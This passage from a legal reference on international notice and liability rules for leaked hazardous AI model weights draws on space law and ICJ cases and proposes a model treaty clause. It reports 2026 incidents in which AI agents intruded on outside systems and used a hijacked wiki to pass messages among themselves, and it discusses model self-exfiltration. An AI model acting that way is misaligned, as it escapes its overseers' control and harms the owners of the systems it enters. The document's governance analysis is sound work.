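Canada left out of its claim the wages and equipment it would have paid for anyway. Schwartz and Berlin (1982) point out in *After the Fall* that it also left out the cost of American help and did not ask for interest. According to *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989), Canada claimed only the extra costs because of a strict reading of the Liability Convention.

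The claim's one serious weakness was that Canada sought clean-up costs for debris that had fallen on almost empty land, while the Liability Convention defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. Canada argued that the dangerous debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use, and that it had a duty to limit the harm. It also argued that the satellite's entry alone had violated its sovereignty, an argument that Schwartz and Berlin considered extremely weak.

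The Soviet Union did not dispute that the satellite was its own. A Soviet scientist confirmed the origin of the debris at a UN meeting three weeks after the crash, and the Soviet embassy did so again in a note in May. But the Soviet government gave no substantial answer to the claim for at least eight months, and it does not seem to have published a legal defence. The two governments negotiated in February, June and November 1980. If the talks had failed, Canada could have asked for a claims commission, but the commission's decision would have been binding only if both sides had agreed.

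On 2 April 1981 Canada and the Soviet Union settled the Cosmos 954 claim for C$3 million, about half the amount claimed and a fifth of what the search had cost. The agreement's three short articles (Government of Canada, 1981) call the payment a "full and final settlement of all matters" connected with the satellite's disintegration. They do not state that the Soviet Union was liable, that a clean-up counts as damage, or that the Soviet Union should have given a warning. Canada also gave up the right it had reserved in its claim to ask for more if further damage came to light.

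The settlement is therefore a weak legal precedent, but absolute liability probably helped the two countries reach it. Canada never had to find out why the controllers had lost the satellite, and the Soviet Union could pay without admitting a mistake. The small sum must also have made it easier to settle.

### Would a leaked model be as easy to claim for?

Canada recovered debris from Cosmos 954 and tested it in its laboratories. One fragment had Cyrillic letters on it. A state harmed by a leaked model would usually have only the results, such as a malicious program or a batch of fraudulent messages, while the weights stayed on the attacker's machine. If the police seized that machine and found an exact copy, a register of hashes would identify it. Otherwise the state would have only the timing and style of the attack as evidence.

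Ownership should be the easiest feature of the Cosmos 954 case to reproduce for AI models. The Soviet Union had reported the satellite's launch to the UN, so an official record identified who had launched it. A register of hazardous research models would serve the same purpose if each entry named a licensing state, though it would not help with a model that a state had kept secret.

Space law also offers a useful way to handle private laboratories. The 2001 Articles would not normally attribute a private laboratory's conduct to the state, but according to *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, the prevailing view is that space law attributes all private space activities to the state concerned. This rule was a compromise between the United States, which wanted to let private companies use space, and the Soviet Union, which wanted to ban them. Governments that disagree about private AI laboratories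 could make the same bargain, allowing companies to hold hazardous models while accepting responsibility for the companies' conduct.

A launching state also keeps that status after it sells the satellite. A similar rule for AI would keep the licensing state liable even after another state had accepted custody of a copy. That would be harsh on a state that had transferred the model carefully, although the transfer agreement could provide for the receiving state to pay part of any compensation.

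Causation would be harder to establish for a leaked model than for Cosmos 954, because criminals or foreign agencies would do most of the harm with the model, whereas the satellite fell without outside interference. The Liability Convention makes no exception for interference by third parties, so a state would apparently have to pay even if a hacker brought down its satellite. Critics find this unfair to the launching state, but an AI agreement that excused states whenever third parties caused the harm would give victims very little compensation.

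Canada's way of counting costs would work for some of the damage. Suppose a health ministry spends $5 million on emergency security work after a leak, including $3 million for staff it already employed. Under Canada's approach, it would claim the other $2 million. The licensing state could still object that hospitals have to repair their systems anyway, and the ministry would need records showing which work the leak made necessary.

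Only Canada had to clean up after Cosmos 954. If a hundred states each claimed as much as Canada did after a model leaked, the licensing state would face claims of about C$604 million, excluding damage from actual attacks. It would have far more reason to contest each claim than the Soviet Union had to contest Canada's.

Canada could also wait until its search was over before claiming its costs. But copies of a model may keep causing harm for years, so an affected state that accepted a single payment for "all matters" would have to guess its future losses. It would do better to settle only for the costs it had already paid and keep the right to claim again.

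## What a duty to report a leak should say

No treaty of the time clearly obliged the Soviet Union to warn Canada about Cosmos 954. AI companies now have reporting duties in the European Union and California, and will have one in New York from January 2027. All three duties require a company to report to a regulator, but none requires the regulator to warn the rest of the world. The two American ones also don't require a company to report stolen weights until somebody is hurt.

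### The European rule

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Companies can sign a voluntary code to show that they comply, and its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets specific deadlines. A signatory has five days to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days to report a death. Breaches include exfiltration, in which the model itself or an unauthorised person accesses the weights or removes them from secure storage.

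The five days begin when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, or that its involvement is reasonably likely. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the company's response and what the company does not yet know. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks.

This is the best of the three rules for leaks, but it has gaps. Whoever posted the LLaMA weights had apparently received them with Meta's authorisation, so a company in Meta's position could argue that no "unauthorised actor" took anything from storage. The AI Act's definitions also override those in the Code of Practice, and the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. A company could therefore argue that a leak is not a serious incident because the copied file has not harmed anyone yet. The Act also exempts testing before a model goes on the market, as Küsters points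 out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, and a hazardous research model never goes on the market.

The events of 2026 did not settle what companies must report. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider that intrusion reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI also filed a report after its agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another. Nobody has said which obligation that report was meant to satisfy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) noted that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be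 to require one.

The AI Office had only 36 staff when it gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in August 2026, The Next Web reported. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions, while lawyers disputed how far the Act reached.

### California and New York wait for an injury

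California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". In the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, exfiltration of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A broader definition that includes property damage appears only in the act's chapter on whistleblowers, where it helps determine which employees the act protects. If criminals used a stolen model to empty a thousand bank accounts, the developer would not have to report the theft unless the losses exceeded a billion dollars, the act's threshold for catastrophic losses.

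A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 24-hour deadline helps little after a leak because it also applies only to critical safety incidents, so the developer does not have to report an imminent risk to others until somebody has already been hurt.

New York copied the condition about death or injury but set a tighter deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or having good reason to believe so. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026).

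Both acts cover only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold meant for the largest commercial systems. A small model that researchers trained to deceive would probably fall below it. New York also exempts its universities' academic research on AI, although universities are obvious candidates to be permitted facilities.

### Why a rule that waits for harm misses leaks

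Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked which AI incidents need an international response. They reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria, which assessors apply in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an exclusion apply, for example for military uses?
3. Did the incident involve help with weapons of mass destruction, exfiltrated weights, or a developer losing control of a model?
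4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the state should tell other countries at once, whether or not anyone has been harmed. This rule is based on the short list of diseases that states must always report under Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations. Gomez and colleagues left out intent because investigators rarely know it in the first days and other countries need the warning regardless.

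They then applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five met the criteria for escalation, including a state-backed hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. Two met the criteria for a milder alert. They discarded the other three, including an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. None of the ten was a leak of weights, so the exercise did not test the trigger for exfiltration.

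The argument for that trigger is still convincing. A laboratory can see that a file has left but not what the thief does with it, and a hospital under attack cannot see where the attacker's model came from. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, conclude that a rule requiring confirmed harm will usually produce a report only after the chance to intervene may have passed. The case against California's SB 53 is stronger than Gomez and colleagues make it. They criticise the law using the wording of its whistleblower chapter, which includes property damage, but the reporting rule leaves property damage out.

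The order of the questions could leave some leaks unreported, however. If an employee walks out with the weights on a disk, AI has not caused the theft, so an official who reads the first question literally could stop there. The second question might exclude a leak from an army laboratory. An agreement should put the trigger for leaks before both questions.

### What governments have promised one another

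In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) accepts that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of AI alone. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) reports that participants in President Emmanuel Macron's Paris talks had backed faster sharing of alerts. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the document was too weak. Without a deadline, a signatory cannot be found late in sharing an alert. The United States and China did not sign, although many of the facilities that could leak a dangerous model would be in those two countries.

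The International Law Commission drafted a more demanding rule in its articles on preventing cross-border harm from lawful but hazardous activities, which it adopted in 2001 along with its articles on state responsibility. Article 17 requires the state where an emergency arises to notify states likely to be affected "without delay and by the most expeditious means" available. It must also give them all the relevant information it has, so it cannot wait until it knows everything.

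Article 17 is a good basis for a notice clause, but it would not be enough by itself. The articles are not a treaty, and they cover only activities that could do harm through their "physical consequences". The Commission explained that a weapons store falls within them because it might blow up, not because somebody might use the weapons. A leaked model resembles the second case, since it does nothing until someone runs it. The articles also let a state withhold information vital to its national security, and a government could claim that almost any information about a hazardous model qualifies.

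The table sets these rules beside the others. "None" means that no specific duty to give notice applied.

| Rule or case | Who tells whom | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Company to AI Office | Awareness or reasonable suspicion | 5 days |
| California, SB 53 | Developer to state emergency office | Discovery, once a leak has killed or injured someone | 15 days, or 24 hours if the risk to life is imminent |
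| New York, RAISE Act | Developer to state financial regulator | Determination or reasonable belief, on the same condition | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the risk to life is imminent |
| American rules on dangerous germs | Laboratory to government | Discovery | Immediately for a theft or loss, with a full form in 7 days |
| Canadian rules on pathogens | Laboratory to government | Not a fixed point | "Without delay" |
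| Foot-and-mouth disease, 2007 | Britain to European Commission and animal health organisation | Confirmation of the disease | 24 hours |
| International Health Regulations | State to WHO | End of an assessment lasting up to 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Biological Weapons Convention returns | State to other members | End of the calendar year | 15 April |
| Convention on Early Notification | State to IAEA and states that may be affected | Accident with an actual or likely release | "Forthwith" |
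| Article 17 | State to states likely to be affected | Emergency | "Without delay" |
| Paris Call | Signatories to one another | Not stated | None |
| LLaMA, the Medicare intrusion, the 1963 test-ban treaty, Cosmos 954 | – | – | None |

Governments generally get less time to warn one another than AI companies get to inform a regulator. Companies should have the shorter deadline, because a government cannot pass on what its laboratory has not reported. If an AI agreement combined the EU's five-day deadline for companies with the health rules' three-day deadline for states, other governments might not hear of a suspected leak for eight days.

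### Suspicion should start a short clock

Because a laboratory may never be able to confirm a leak, the duty should begin with reasonable suspicion, as it does in the EU and will in New York. To reduce disputes, the agreement could list signs that always trigger the duty, such as a large outgoing transfer that nobody can explain, a missing storage device, or a file found outside the facility whose hash matches the register.

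A duty to report suspected leaks would produce false alarms. If twenty permitted facilities each had one unexplained transfer a month, they would send 240 notices a year. The American programme for dangerous germs handles a similar number, so this is manageable, but governments would soon stop reading the notices if they all received every one. The treaty body should therefore hold a notice of a merely suspected leak for up to three days while the facility checks its logs. It should close the case if the logs show that no usable copy left, and notify the other states if the logs are missing or unclear.

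The clock should start when anyone responsible for the facility's security has grounds to suspect a leak. If it starts only once senior managers are involved or an investigation ends, the laboratory controls its own deadline, as the Medicare delay showed. According to The Next Web, Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had also known about the German wiki for weeks before they said anything.

The time limit for reporting a leak should start no later than the moment when the monitoring required by the licence would have raised an alarm. Otherwise, laboratories could gain time by neglecting to monitor their models. Investigators could usually establish that moment only afterwards, so the rule would not speed up the notice in a particular case.

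Twenty-four hours is enough for the facility's first notice if the notice can be short. American germ laboratories must report a theft even sooner, but a tighter deadline would achieve little more here because copying a model file takes only minutes. The notice is useful after the copying, while the thief is finding chips to run the model on and working out what it can do.

### From the facility to every state

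The licensing state would have to write the facility's duty into national law or the licence, because treaties generally bind states, not companies. After receiving the facility's notice, the state should have another 24 hours to forward it to the treaty body, even if its officials doubt that anything has leaked. If officials were allowed to verify the leak first, they could delay an embarrassing report, as a health ministry can by keeping an assessment open.

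Under Article 17, the warning would go to states "likely to be affected", which after a leak means every party. Each party should have a contact point staffed at all hours. Countries outside the agreement could suffer just as much, so the treaty body should be free to warn them too.

With these deadlines, other states would hear of a confirmed leak about two days after the first suspicion, and of an unresolved suspicion within five days. The Code of Practice allows a company five days just to tell its regulator.

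After an agent intrusion, the facility should also warn the owner of the computers directly.

### What the notice should contain

California's reporting form asks for the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the developer was using the model internally. A regulator could open a file with that, but a bank could not defend itself. The first notice of a leak should contain:

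- the model's entry in the register, and whether all of its weights have gone;
- the period in which the leak happened and how the copy got out, as far as anyone knows;
- the kinds of attack that the model makes easier, and what defenders should do first;
- the name of someone who can answer questions at any hour.

The facility should mark whatever it does not know as unknown. The licensing state should not be able to withhold these items on national security grounds, although it could withhold other information.

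The EU's four-week interval between updates is too long for a leaked model. If Meta had reported the LLaMA leak on 8 March 2023, five days after the torrent appeared, its first update would have been due on 5 April, after both Alpaca and Vicuna had come out. Weekly updates would be better for the first two months.

### Warning states without helping thieves

A notice could make the leak worse. Criminals would learn from it that a model worth finding was in circulation, and a thief who had taken the file without understanding it might learn what the model could do. The thief would also learn that the facility had noticed the theft, and might copy the weights elsewhere before the police arrived. If the thief had used a software flaw, a notice that described the flaw could expose any other laboratories that still had it.

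These are good reasons to keep the first notice confidential, but they do not justify silence. The most dangerous person is the one who already has the file, and defenders can prepare for that person only if somebody warns them. In California and New York, reports stay out of the public record indefinitely, and regulators publish only anonymised summaries once a year. The public might therefore not hear of a leak in early January until the following January, and even then would not learn which model had leaked.

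A hundred governments would probably not keep a notice confidential for long either, as the leak of Wuhan's internal notices suggests. The notice to all states should therefore leave out anything that would help a thief if it became public, such as the address of a copy, the details of an unrepaired flaw or instructions for drawing out the model's dangerous abilities. The treaty body could hold those details and give them to the people who need them, starting with the security staff of the other permitted facilities. Each government could tell its hospitals and banks what to patch without explaining why.

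A public notice should follow as soon as anyone can download the model or an attacker has used it, because secrecy then protects very little. Otherwise, it should follow within 30 days. The treaty body could allow one 30-day extension if police were close to recovering the only copy, but the licensing state should not be able to grant itself one.

### Near misses and reports from outsiders

Under the Code of Practice, a near miss is a serious incident that could have happened but did not. A company has to mention near misses only when it reports an actual incident that seems connected to them. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires reports of near misses on their own. Their framework would call for an alert if a near miss revealed a weakness that other developers might share. For example, they chose an alert for a case in which security researchers got into an exposed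 database on a platform for AI agents in under three minutes.

An AI agreement could use the same test. Facilities should report every near miss to their own regulator, including each brief exposure of a model, so that the regulator can add up the exposures. For most near misses, the treaty body needs only a quarterly summary. But if the cause is a flaw that other facilities may share, the treaty body should receive a report within 24 hours, as it would for a leak, because the same flaw could cause a leak elsewhere.

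Outsiders will sometimes notice a leak first. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a group representing small technology firms, pointed out that almost everything known about the Hugging Face intrusion came from OpenAI. There was a second account only because Hugging Face had caught the intruder itself. California and New York both let the public report incidents, and a treaty body should too. If somebody sent it a suspicious file, the body could compare the file's hash with the register without asking any government's permission. If the evidence was less clear, it should question the licensing state privately and expect an answer within 24 hours, which would also limit the damage from malicious rumours.

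Employees will often know the most about a leak. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report concerns to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, but it does not mention an international body. The agreement should require each licensing state to extend such protection to reports made to the treaty body.

### Making notice safer than silence

A government may fear that reporting a leak will be treated as confessing to a breach. The agreement should state that a notice is not an admission and does not adopt the facility's conduct as the state's own. The European Commission takes a similar position on reports by companies, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. A narrow protection would be more likely to hold. A state could still be responsible for bad security, and other states could use the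 logs to prove it, but not the notice itself. Staff who promptly report their own honest mistakes should be protected from punishment, as they are under blame-free reporting.

States that report a leak also need protection from their partners' reactions, as South Africa's experience after reporting Omicron showed. Other governments could reasonably refuse to send more models to a facility that had just leaked one, but they should not be able to cut the country off from chips or shared research just for reporting the leak.

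A company that fails to report a leak should lose more money than the leak itself would have cost it. California can fine a company for failing to report only if its annual revenue is above $500 million, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of that revenue. New York can fine a company up to $3 million for a repeat offence. The EU's maximum of 3% of revenue would be $15 million for a company with revenue of $500 million and far more for a much larger one, so it is the better model for national law.

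A treaty body is unlikely to collect fines from the United States or China, but it could make other consequences automatic. If a leak is reported late, inspectors should be able to enter the facility without a further vote, and the licensing state should be unable to register new hazardous models until the inspection is finished. A government that wants to continue its research would take this more seriously than criticism, and enforcement would not depend on another state being willing to start a dispute.

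### A model clause

The following clause is this reference's own proposal and does not come from any existing agreement.

1. A licensing state shall require each permitted facility to notify it within 24 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect a leak or an agent intrusion. Time runs from when those responsible for security had such grounds, or would have had them if the facility had carried out the monitoring its licence requires. The facility shall also warn the owner of any computer that an agent has entered.
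2. The licensing state shall forward the notice to the treaty body within 24 hours of receiving it, whether or not it has verified the facts.
3. The treaty body shall inform all parties in confidence, immediately if the leak is confirmed and otherwise within 72 hours, unless the facility's logs show that no usable copy left authorised custody.
4. The notice shall identify the model, the time and manner of the leak, the attacks to expect and the recommended defences, and shall state what remains unknown. The licensing state shall update it weekly for two months and then monthly until the treaty body closes the case.
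5. The treaty body shall publish a notice once the model is openly available or an attacker has used it, and in any case within 30 days. It may extend that period once, by up to 30 days.
6. Any person may report a suspected leak to the treaty body. The licensing state shall answer the body's questions within 24 hours and shall protect the person from retaliation.
7. A notice is not an admission of a breach, and no party shall penalise another for giving one. Failure to give notice on time is a breach, whatever caused the leak. It entitles the treaty body to inspect the facility and bars the licensing state from registering new hazardous research models until the inspection ends.

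## Whether a leak is an accident or a breach

A state that reports a leak on time has met its duty to give notice, but the agreement must also determine whether the leak itself was a breach. It could adopt one of three rules:

- Under a strict rule, every leak is a breach.
- Under a due diligence rule, a leak is a breach only if the licensing state failed to take proper care to prevent it.
- Under a rule of separate duties, a leak is never a breach in itself, but poor supervision, silence and obstruction are, whether or not a model gets out.

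The table applies each rule on its own to four situations.

| What happened | Strict rule | Due diligence rule | Separate duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful state; a thief uses an unknown flaw; prompt notice | Breach | Accident | Accident |
| Careful state; same theft; notice a month late | Breach | Accident | Breach |
| State ignores a known fault; a model leaks | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| State ignores a known fault; nothing leaks | No breach | No breach | Breach |

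Separate duties seem the best choice, provided that after a leak the licensing state has to prove it supervised the facility properly.

### The case for a strict rule

A strict rule suits leaks because nobody can undo the harm. Once a copy is out, hospitals must prepare for attacks however careful the licensing state was. That state chose to take the risk, benefits from the research, and could have avoided the danger by refusing the licence, while other states had no such choice.

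A strict rule is also easy to apply. If police find a file on a criminal's computer and its hash matches the register, the affected state has nearly all the proof it needs. It does not have to know how the thief got in, and the licensing state does not have to reveal its security arrangements to defend itself. The rule also gives governments a reason to keep improving security after they meet the official standard, which is likely to lag behind what attackers can do.

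The rule is least fair when a foreign intelligence service steals the model. Suppose state B's spies steal a model from a facility in state A that met every security requirement. A is in breach as soon as the copy leaves, while B's part may stay secret for years, and B could even join the states demanding reparation. Article 39 of the 2001 Articles would reduce what B received if A could prove the theft, but A would still be in breach. Supporters of the rule could reply that A should not have held a model it could not protect. That is a reasonable argument for licensing fewer models, but no government can guarantee that another government's spies will never succeed.

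A strict rule would make a breach easy to prove once a copy of the model turned up, but it would also discourage honest reporting. Such a rule suited the 1963 test-ban treaty because other countries could detect the debris with their own instruments. After a model leaks, the licensing state may be the only government that knows. Its officials would be reporting a breach however careful they had been, so the state would have a reason to say nothing and hope that no copy was found. A promise that notice is not an admission would do little to reassure them if other states had to prove only that the leak happened.

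### The case for a due diligence rule

International law usually requires a state to exercise due diligence in preventing harm by private parties, so harm alone does not prove a breach. In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina sued Uruguay for authorising mills on the river between them. The International Court of Justice held in 2010 that due diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules, enforce them with some vigilance and exercise administrative control over operators. A government that wrote excellent security rules for AI laboratories but never checked whether the laboratories followed them would fail this test.

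Deep seabed mining is regulated much like permitted facilities. A private company may mine only if a state sponsors it, and the sponsor must ensure that the company obeys the rules. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, advised that this is a duty of conduct, so a sponsor that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures is not liable for the company's failures. The required care can increase as knowledge improves, and it is greater for riskier activities.

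In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice applied the same standard but called it "stringent" for protecting the climate, because the risk is serious and affects every state. The Court repeated that a duty to prevent harm does not require a state to guarantee the outcome. States must, however, assess risks, follow science and international standards, take precautions where necessary, and notify and consult others as appropriate.

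A model that anyone can download puts every state at risk, as greenhouse gas emissions do, so the Court's climate opinion is relevant even though it is not binding and does not concern AI. The Court's allowance for each state's capabilities is less suitable for AI, because no country has to license a dangerous model, whereas every country emits greenhouse gases and a poor one cannot simply stop. The Seabed Disputes Chamber generally held rich and poor states that sponsor seabed mining to the same standard, partly because companies might otherwise register in countries with weak rules. AI companies could look for lenient licences in the same way, so the AI agreement should also hold every state to one standard.

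A due diligence rule is fair because it distinguishes a government that did everything reasonable from one that did nothing, and it would probably persuade more states to join. A careless state could not escape responsibility by arguing that a skilled thief would have succeeded anyway. The International Court of Justice held in its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide that this argument does not excuse a failure to take reasonable measures, although it can affect compensation.

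Carelessness would be hard to prove because the licensing state and its laboratory hold almost all the evidence. Other governments would need the inspection reports, the logs and the correspondence about known faults. Experts could then argue for years about what counted as reasonable security at the time. A state that neglected a facility would also breach nothing unless a model escaped, so its partners could not complain before then.

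### The case for separate duties

In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held a state responsible without establishing who had caused the danger. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 45 sailors died. *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the Court's summary of its judgment, says that who had laid the mines remained "a matter for conjecture". The Court nevertheless found, by 11 votes to 5, that Albania was responsible because it must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. Similarly, a government might not be responsible for a theft from a private laboratory but could be responsible for keeping quiet about it.

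In Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform the river commission it shared with Argentina before authorising the mills, but not its duty to protect the river from pollution. Argentina could therefore establish a breach without proving environmental damage.

The Paris climate agreement combines the two types of duty, according to the Court's 2025 opinion. Preparing and submitting a national climate plan is an obligation of result, while taking measures to carry it out requires due diligence. An AI agreement could treat registration, inspection and notification as obligations of result, because governments control whether they happen, and require due diligence in preventing theft. The Court added that submitting a plan is not enough if its content is inadequate. By the same reasoning, a leak notice that said only that "an incident" had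 occurred would not satisfy the duty to report.

If the duties to prevent leaks and to report them are separate, a government that took proper care is in breach only if it fails to report a leak, so it has a good reason to report. Other states could also complain before anything escaped, for example about a skipped inspection or an unrepaired fault like the drains at Pirbright.

A separate liability rule could require the licensing state to pay for harm from a leak even if no one had broken the agreement. Such a rule could answer a critic who objects that a leaked model might shut down hospitals in twenty countries without any breach, since finding a careful state in breach would not repair the damage.

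The rule would give a careless government less reason to be honest. Officials who had skipped inspections would expose that failure by reporting a theft. The Soviet government had a similar reason to lie about Sverdlovsk. Any rule that penalises poor supervision has this drawback. The agreement can reduce it by penalising concealment more heavily than neglect, and by protecting employees who reveal what their government has hidden.

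The agreement could also make responsibility easier to prove, though not as easy as under the strict rule. Once the treaty body has established that a leak occurred, it should presume a breach unless the licensing state shows that it met its duties of supervision. A careful state would have the records to show this. The presumption might make some governments more reluctant to report leaks, but much less so than a rule under which even perfect records were no defence.

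### What proper supervision would include

The agreement should describe supervision in enough detail for an inspector to tell whether a state has provided it. A general promise of "appropriate security" would let each government judge its own compliance.

The security standard should specify which attackers a facility must be able to resist. If it covers only criminals, a state can call any theft by a foreign intelligence service an accident. For the most dangerous models, the standard should also cover foreign intelligence services, which may mean keeping the weights on machines with no outside connection. If researchers need a connection, the facility can limit its speed. At one megabit per second, copying a 140-gigabyte model takes about 13 days, which gives staff time to notice. A slow connection does not stop an employee from copying the model onto a disk and carrying it out.

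Inspectors should test equipment as well as read documents. They could put a harmless file of the same size beside the real model and hire a team to try to steal the file. Some inspections should be unannounced, and the inspectors should not work for the department that pays for the research.

Access logs should record every person and program that opens or copies the weights. A thief or a dishonest government might alter the logs, so the facility should keep a second copy elsewhere and send the treaty body a hash of each day's log. The hash would not reveal the log's contents, but if anyone changed a line, the log would no longer match its hash. The treaty body would also notice at once if a day's hash failed to arrive.

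The duty to repair known faults needs a deadline. For example, a facility could have 14 days to repair a serious fault and would have to take the model off the affected machines in the meantime. The regulator would need the power to suspend the licence if the facility refused, and the state would be in breach if the regulator failed to use that power. These failures should be among the easiest to prove, because the facility's emails will usually show when it learned of the fault.

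A state that meets all these requirements may still lose a model. If the thief used a method that the standard did not cover, the leak would be an accident, and the treaty body should revise the standard for every facility.

### Why force majeure would seldom excuse a theft

A state in breach might claim force majeure, the excuse for irresistible or unforeseen events that make it impossible to perform an obligation. Article 23 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) rules out this excuse if the state's own conduct helped to cause the situation or if the state had assumed the risk.

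Most thefts would fail this test. If a thief used a password that the facility should have changed, the state's lax supervision helped cause the loss. If the thief used a flaw that nobody knew about, the state could call the flaw unforeseen, but not the attempted theft, which the security rules exist to prevent. In a March 2026 article on military and intelligence uses of AI, the legal researcher Nuno Marques similarly argued that a state can hardly call an attack through well-documented weaknesses unforeseeable, and that only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented attack might break the chain of responsibility.

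It would also be hard to show that keeping the model safe was impossible. The facility could have kept it offline, or the government could have refused the licence. Both would have made research harder, but an arbitration tribunal held in 1990 that difficulty does not amount to impossibility, in a dispute between New Zealand and France over the bombing of the ship *Rainbow Warrior*.

A state would have a stronger claim to force majeure if a foreign army seized the facility. Even then, other states could ask why the facility had no means of erasing the weights before the soldiers arrived. Force majeure could more easily excuse a state for giving late notice of a leak, for instance if an earthquake had cut the facility's communications for two days.

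A licence might not be enough to show that the state had assumed the risk of theft. Under the official commentary on Article 23, a state must assume the risk unequivocally and towards the states to which it owes the obligation. The agreement should therefore expressly rule out theft as an excuse if the security standard required the facility to resist that type of attack.

### A transfer presented as a theft

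A government might want to give a model that it could not lawfully export to an ally, or to a hacking group that works for the government. It could hand over a copy, delete the logs and report a theft. If the agreement treated a properly reported theft as an accident, the government could pass off the deliberate transfer as one.

The agreement should therefore ban deliberate transfers, except between permitted facilities. Scher and colleagues quote a useful model, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule that nuclear-armed states may not transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. But their own draft agreement has no equivalent rule for weights.

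Proving a deliberate transfer would be difficult. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain alleged that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help or consent. The Court refused to accept such a serious charge without more certainty. It also held that a state does not have to disprove an accusation merely because the events happened on its territory. But because a victim state often cannot get direct evidence from inside another country, the Court allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", as quoted in *Corfu Channel Case*.

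The Court's inferences about Albania are a useful guide. Albania had been watching its waters closely, and naval experts concluded that its coastguards must have noticed the ships, which spent at least two hours laying mines near the shore. After the explosions, Albania protested against the British navy's activity but not against the minelaying, and did not open a judicial investigation. The Court found that this behaviour made sense only if Albania had known about the mines and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

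A government that had given a model away might complain about foreign inspectors but show little interest in finding the supposed thief. An innocent government would normally want to know who had stolen the model, although it might keep its investigation secret to avoid alerting suspects.

Missing logs should count against the licensing state, but they do not prove a transfer, because a competent thief would also delete them. If the facility held the only copy of the logs, their absence mainly shows poor supervision. But if a second copy kept at a government office disappeared in the same week, an inside job becomes much more likely.

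Late notice is also ambiguous. A delay could give the recipient time to copy and hide the model, but officials can lose weeks through ordinary confusion, as both OpenAI and Services Australia did after the Medicare intrusion. It would be more suspicious if the recipient had rented suitable chips before the supposed theft, or if officials had switched off an alarm that day. Several such facts together could justify a finding of deliberate transfer where one alone would not.

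The burden of proof should depend on the accusation. The licensing state should have to prove that it supervised the facility properly, because it holds the evidence. A state that alleges a deliberate transfer should have to prove it, because the charge is much graver and a rival could easily make it in bad faith. Under this division, a government that leaves a facility unguarded so that an ally can take a model would still be responsible for failing to supervise it. Other states might never prove what the officials intended, but they could prove, for example, that nobody had inspected the building for two years.

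The agreement also needs a rule for governments that refuse to hand over evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain declined to produce certain naval orders because they were secret, and the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal. A licensing state could withhold its logs on the same grounds. The treaty body should offer to examine them confidentially on site. If the state still refuses, the body should be able to assume that the logs would have shown poor supervision.

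A government that suspects a breach should not collect the evidence by force. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel without Albania's consent, and Britain later argued that it needed to secure the mines as evidence. The Court held unanimously that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty, though it treated Albania's failures as extenuating circumstances. A state that hacked into a foreign laboratory to copy its logs could face a similar ruling, so states need a lawful way to request an inspection.

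### What a finding of breach could lead to

A breach could have severe consequences under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft appears on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. It would ban large training runs and much AI research, and a new international agency would supervise the ban. Its drafters say they are not experts in international law and offer it as an illustration.

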